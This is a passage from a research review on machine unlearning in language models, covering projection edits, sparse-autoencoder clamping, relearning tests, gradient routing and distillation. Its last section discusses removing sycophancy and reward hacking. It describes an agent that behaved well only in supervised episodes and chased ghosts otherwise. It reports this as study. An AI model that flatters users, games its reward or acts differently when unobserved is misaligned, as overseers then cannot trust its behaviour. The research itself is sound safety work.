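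The paper offers thin evidence for its main claim, that harmless abilities survive. Ronchetti reports at least 99.4% "accuracy" on legitimate questions for every edited model, but this figure counts any answer that isn't a refusal, whether right or wrong, and the models scored at least 99.6% before the edit. In his stress test of Qwen, he also reports no change in this figure for a version trained without the projection. Only MMLU measures knowledge, and it shows a large loss in Granite. The paper doesn't compare the projection with RMU or NPO, so it can't show that the projection preserves more than they do for the same amount of forgetting.

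A more basic obstacle may be that the mathematical guarantee for harmless knowledge also protects much of the hazardous knowledge. Suppose that harmless questions use only the first of two activation coordinates, and that a hazardous request produces (4, 1). The projection protects the first coordinate, so the edit can act only on (0, 1), and most of the hazardous activation passes through unchanged. Ronchetti points out that the protected directions take up only about 8% of the dimensions in the layers he edited. However, they carry 95% of the harmless signal, and if the two uses overlap as much as he argues, they probably carry much of the hazardous signal too.

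### Removing knowledge with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might avoid this problem if they could split a subject into parts that a person can inspect and choose between. Farrell and colleagues tried this with biology in two Gemma models of about two billion parameters. To be reasonably sure that a model knew an answer, they used only questions that it answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four options. The first-generation Gemma model did this for 172 of the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP.

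They began with a single feature, number 9163, which is active on text about evolution, mutation and natural selection. In an SAE, an active feature contributes its activation f times its direction d to the model's activations. Setting f to zero, the usual ablation, had no noticeable effect on their example question about antibiotic resistance in bats. The model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. So they set f to a negative value −c whenever the feature was active, which changes the model's activations by

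−(f + c) · d

With an f of 5 and a c of 20, this moves the activation by 25 units, while ablation would move it by 5. At a c of about 20, the model put more than 99% probability on a wrong answer. It gave wrong answers in 19 of the 24 orders. Ablation failed, which suggests that other features carry the same information and that the stronger edit works by pushing the model towards something else. The stronger edit is therefore similar to the conditional steering used against sycophancy, with the SAE feature as the detector.

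Farrell and colleagues tried to remove more of the subject by clamping 10, 20 or 50 features at once in Gemma 2 2B. They chose features that were often active on the hazardous biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia text, and compared clamping with RMU at a range of settings. At similar levels of forgetting, clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but it seemed to harm the prediction of ordinary web text less. The researchers concluded that SAEs or the intervention method would have to improve before the approach could compete with fine-tuning.

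Their measure of side effects also omits the knowledge most likely to be lost. The unrelated questions covered US history, geography, computer science and human ageing. Feature 9163 responds to evolution in general, which is school biology, and no test checked whether the edited models could still explain it. RMU had preserved performance on college biology but not on introductory virology, so a comparison at equal forgetting ought to include both subjects.

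Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the chosen directions matter. They still intervened when the selected features were active, but pushed the activations along the directions of random features. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage to ordinary text. In the older model, random directions worked just as well, so the SAE may have only detected biology there, while the push simply disrupted the answer. The weights stayed the same in both models, so anyone with a copy could switch the edit off.

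Among later SAE methods, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) continues with clamping, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) also intervenes while the model runs. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastive SAEs to try to make removal more selective. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues introduced CRISP in 2025 to make removal persistent, which would matter most for models whose weights anyone can download.

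## Whether removed knowledge and behaviour come back

A model that scores near chance on a subject after unlearning may have lost the knowledge, or it may still store the knowledge and fail to use it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal then requires

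I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much the weights reveal about Y. If the organisation had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date instead, the weights after unlearning should look the same, apart from random variation between training runs.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so researchers use relearning tests. Deeb and Roger see two problems with the simplest version, which counts the training steps until the removed knowledge returns. There is often no baseline for how many steps count as fast. And training on the removed facts teaches them again, so their return doesn't prove they were still in the weights.

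### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger avoid the second problem by testing the model on facts left out of the retraining. They start with a set of independent facts, so knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest. They unlearn the whole set, retrain the model on one part, T, and test it on the other part, V. T contains none of the facts in V, so any that the model recovers must still have been in its weights. Retraining on T merely undoes the model's general tendency to withhold such facts.

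They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from pre-training: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with most of the overlap between questions removed. They split each set into five parts of 157 questions, retrained on four and tested on the fifth. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. In the main comparison, no method could cost the model more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. The outcome is

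recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model / accuracy on V of the original model

with both models measured after the same retraining.

Most of the knowledge survived every unlearning method, with recovery rates of at least 88% on all three sets. These rates slightly overstate how much survived, because correct guesses count as recovery. If the original model scored 80% and the unlearned one 70.4%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have regained only about 83% of the original's margin over guessing.

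Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the years the model had supposedly forgotten. So the need to protect other abilities is not the only reason these methods fail.

The results were different for a fourth set, invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so the latter two methods probably removed nearly all of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks that test unlearning on invented facts taught by fine-tuning.

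To check that their test can detect hidden knowledge, they built a model that certainly contained some. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

A low recovery rate is weaker evidence than a high one. If an edit hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The design also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because any example of a skill helps teach it.

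Later studies, described below, have also found that unlearned material returns quickly. It can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) review earlier work and report that supposedly forgotten information has resurfaced after quantisation, a routine step that stores the weights less precisely to save memory.

### Does locating knowledge first make its removal last?

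Knowledge may return because the edit changed the wrong weights. If so, interpretability could help by showing where a model stores a fact.

Researchers had often checked a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing that place and seeing whether the answer changed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) cast doubt on this test, pointing out that a successful edit doesn't show that the place was necessary or the best one to edit. The paper also found that the apparent location of a fact was a poor guide to where an edit would work.

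Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that the answer depends on which step of the model's recall one locates. When a model completes "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of", some MLP layers look up the sport and add it to the activations for the name. Other components then extract the sport and turn it into a word. Methods that trace which components affect the output tend to pick out the extraction step. An edit there can block the usual answer but leave the lookup intact, so a differently worded question may still get the old answer.

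Guo and colleagues looked for the lookup step in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They fine-tuned only those layers so that the model gave a different sport. To test whether the change lasted, they retrained the edited models on half of the edited facts and tested the other half, much as Deeb and Roger had done. The original answers returned more slowly than after other edits, or not at all. Edits guided by output tracing were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. The advantage of editing the lookup layers was clearest when they changed 16 or 64 individual athletes, and less clear when they changed every athlete in a sport.

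*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions of a model worked as well as changing the regions picked by a localisation method. It concludes that the causal link between finding the right parameters and successful unlearning is in doubt.

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so comparing one localisation method with another shows only whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They continued the pre-training of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of invented people. They divided these people into six groups and gave each a different random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change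 any. They then used unlearning methods to try to remove what the models had learned about three of the groups and keep the rest.

The leading methods stopped the models from giving out the details, but most of their changes missed the weights that stored the details, and attacks brought them back. When Boglioni and colleagues limited a simple gradient-based method to those weights, it removed the details and the removal resisted the same attacks. This is good evidence that where an edit is made can determine whether removal lasts, even if it makes little difference to the model's answers immediately afterwards.

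It doesn't show that interpretability can find the right location in an ordinary model, where a fact learned in the usual way may be spread over many weights that also do other things. The models also learned these details late in training, and Deeb and Roger's results with birthdays suggest that knowledge learned late may be easier to remove.

Further training can also change which parts of a model are responsible for a skill or piece of knowledge. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) reports considerable change for skills that depend mainly on attention, so an earlier analysis is of little use for choosing weights. Knowledge stored mainly in MLP layers, such as the biology in WMDP, moves much less. This is encouraging for removing hazardous knowledge but less so for sycophancy, since several of the more successful edits against sycophancy targeted attention heads.

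How well unlearning works may also depend on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tested the same three unlearning algorithms on different models, using the same data. With all three, models that represented the unwanted knowledge more separately from other knowledge forgot more of it for the same loss of other knowledge. A developer might therefore gain more from training a model to keep subjects separate than from trying to locate them after training.

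### Training a fresh copy on the edited model's outputs

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether an edit's effect would last if the edit seemed perfect judging by the model's answers. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another of the same size on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's word predictions in both languages until the two models' predictions hardly differed.

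The bilingual model's outputs no longer showed any knowledge of Korean. But when the researchers trained it and the English-only model on Korean, the bilingual model learned much faster. A third model, which they had trained from random weights to copy the same predictions, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The results were similar for removing multiplication and division. Training a model to match the outputs of one that never had a skill is therefore not enough to remove the skill, because it can remain in the original weights without appearing in the outputs.

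Distillation means training one model to copy another's outputs. Real developers have no ideal model to copy, so Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method and then distilled the result into a model with random weights. The new model learned to behave like the unlearned one, but relearned the removed skill much more slowly than the unlearned one did.

This amounts to training a model from scratch, so they also tried a cheaper version. It damages the unlearned model and then repairs it:

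θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is a set of random weights, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the amount of noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 paired with a random value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.21. Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight, and Lee and colleagues found that shrinking without noise could also work. They then distilled the unlearned model's outputs into the damaged copy, usually until the copy regained 95% of the performance on the skills they wanted to keep.

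Damaging the model more made the removal more lasting, but the repair then took more compute. At the strongest setting, the removed skills were as hard to recover as in a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. This took 60–80% of the compute needed for such retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data.

That is still a lot of compute for one edit to a large model. But many developers already distil large models into smaller ones, and unlearning first would add little to the compute they use. The result also depends on the unlearning method. In the arithmetic test, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for a method that makes the model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible. The copy distilled from the RMU model was also less resistant to relearning.

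The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the lower-compute version to Gemma 2 2B, and the model relearned the WMDP material more slowly than after unlearning alone. But its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods struck a similar balance between resistance to relearning and MMLU performance. The researchers think the model needed more distillation, since the distillation data was only 0.015% the size of its original training data. So far, the method has shown a clear advantage only in small models and on skills that are easy to separate, such as English and Korean.

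### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

A developer can decide before training where a model will store unwanted knowledge, instead of searching for it afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, reserve part of a network for an unwanted subject. During training, the whole network processes every text, but texts on that subject mainly change the reserved part. The developer then deletes this part and briefly trains the rest to repair the damage.

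Leaving the unwanted text out of the training data, instead of editing the model afterwards, requires finding all of it, which is difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that one classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it would have removed more than 8% of the training data.

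Gradient routing can cope with missing labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned something about the subject, they also help to predict unlabelled text on it, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from. In one demonstration, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single coordinate of the activations, and related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that coordinate.

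One study tested removal on a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When some of the forest and tree stories were unlabelled, routing removed the subject better than filtering did, and it kept this advantage after the model was retrained on 64 of those stories. When all of them were correctly labelled, removal by filtering lasted longest. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, especially when more text was routed.

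In a larger model, with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology. Deleting the reserved weights at first harmed the model's prediction of ordinary web text more than its prediction of hazardous biology text. The researchers repaired the model with a short period of training on web text, then retrained it on two hazardous biology texts. Its loss was then 0.18 higher than before the deletion on biology text and 0.03 higher on web text, which correspond to increases in perplexity of about 20% and 3%. The removal was selective and partly survived retraining, but a 20% increase is far from a complete loss of the knowledge.

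Selective gradient masking, the improved version that Shilov and colleagues developed, treats text in three ways during training:

| Text | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Only the reserved weights change |
| Labelled as something else | The reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest learns to work without them |
| Unlabelled | Training proceeds as usual |

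Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each block, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They also applied RMU to a normally trained model. To test relearning, they counted how many steps of retraining each model needed to predict biology text as well as a normally trained model.

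| Method | Steps until biology returned |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Filtering out biology | 325 |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

Any model can learn biology with enough training, so a reasonable standard for removal is that relearning should take about as long as learning for the first time. Selective gradient masking meets this standard here. It also kept more knowledge of medicine, chemistry and the environment than the stricter filter did, but the model needed about 5–6% more compute to reach the same performance on general text. To account for this difference, Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same performance on general text. Later in the retraining, it relearned biology at about the same rate as the model trained without biology articles. The method therefore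 seems about as robust as ordinary filtering, but not more robust.

In another test, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The rest of the network learned about as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, less than 1% as many. This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but nobody knows whether the trend continues in models a thousand times larger.

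One training run can produce two models, one with the reserved weights and one without. A developer could then give approved researchers the full version, as the WMDP team had suggested, without paying for a second training run. But the developer has to choose the subject before pre-training, so the method can't be used on an existing model. Shilov and colleagues' models were also too small for a meaningful test on WMDP. And deleting knowledge from the weights doesn't stop a user from supplying it in a prompt.

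### What should count as unlearning?

Yoon, Jun and No argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" too freely. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting the influence of specific training data. If D is the training data and F the part to be forgotten, the requirement is

distance(unlearned model, model retrained on D without F) ≤ τ

where τ is a small tolerance. Because training is partly random, the comparison is between the whole range of models that each process could produce. By this standard, gradient ascent and NPO suppress outputs, RMU obscures knowledge by scrambling activations, and training a model to say "I don't know" is a kind of refusal. On their reading, WMDP measures how well a method suppresses a capability.

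The choice of word affects what researchers measure. Many benchmarks reward a model for failing to answer questions about the forget set. But a model retrained without that data might guess some answers correctly or know them from other sources, so getting every answer wrong can be a sign that unlearning failed. These benchmarks can also pass a model that has not unlearned the data. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked solutions to maths problems without permission, and later has to remove their influence. If the model refuses those problems but keeps the general mathematical ability it gained from the solutions, it has not unlearned them.

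Yoon and colleagues say researchers can compare against a substitute for a retrained model, such as a checkpoint from before the model saw the data, if they explain what the substitute stands for. This is their reply to some people's objection that nobody can afford to retrain a large model just to provide a comparison. They would also accept terms such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each comes with suitable evidence.

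Their definition suits privacy and copyright requests better than it suits hazardous knowledge. A developer who removes one paper on virology doesn't want the model to give the same dangerous answer because it also learned it from another source. Deeb and Roger's definition rules this out by requiring that the answer not be in the weights at all. Lee and colleagues likewise treat the forget set as examples of an ability to be removed, whether or not they were in the training data.

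Matching a retrained model's outputs also does not guarantee that removal will last, yet Yoon and colleagues' definition allows a comparison of outputs alone. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model would have passed that comparison, because its predictions almost perfectly matched those of a model that had never seen Korean. Yoon and colleagues do recommend adding recovery tests, and Lee and colleagues' experiment shows why they are necessary.

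In their survey, Xu and colleagues apply the word more broadly, to whole systems. An AI agent may keep information in saved memories or a search index, so the information can return even if the weights no longer contain it. Xu and colleagues distinguish robustness, which is resistance to attempts at recovery, from persistence, which is whether the removal lasts through later updates and normal use. A method could pass a test of robustness but fail a test of persistence, or the reverse.

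### Do edits against sycophancy and reward hacking last?

Almost all of this evidence concerns knowledge, languages or arithmetic, and it is unclear how far it applies to behaviour. Neither the pruning against sycophancy nor the automated researchers' repairs were tested to see whether the removed behaviour comes back, but further training largely undid the similar pruning against harmful answers.

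Researchers can't simply repeat Deeb and Roger's design for sycophancy, because a few examples of flattery can teach a model to flatter in other situations. The return of flattery after such training would not show that it had survived the edit. As in the test with Korean, researchers would need to see how quickly a similar model that never had the behaviour learns it. Such a model is hard to find for sycophancy, which models already show before preference training. It should be easier to find for reward hacking, because a copy saved before reinforcement learning rarely cheats. Researchers could give that copy and the edited model the same training and compare how soon each begins to cheat.

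Even complete removal might not last if the training that caused the behaviour continues. Suppose an edit lowers the rate at which a model endorses users' false beliefs to 5%, and each later round of preference training doubles the odds of endorsement. The rate would rise to about 10% after one round, 17% after two and 30% after three. The model would be learning sycophancy again, so a more thorough edit would only delay its return.

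Cloud and colleagues tried to address such a cause during reinforcement learning. Their agent moved around a small grid, where it was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The reward distinguished between the two only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were under supervision. With ordinary training, it learned to avoid ghosts under supervision and to go to nearby ghosts otherwise.

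Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing on the supervised episodes to train separate parts of the network for reaching diamonds and for reaching ghosts, then used only the diamond part. With 5% supervision, this agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much. They did not retrain it to see whether the unwanted behaviour returned. They warn that the method works only if the remaining part can act sensibly by itself, which may not be true of a more complex model.
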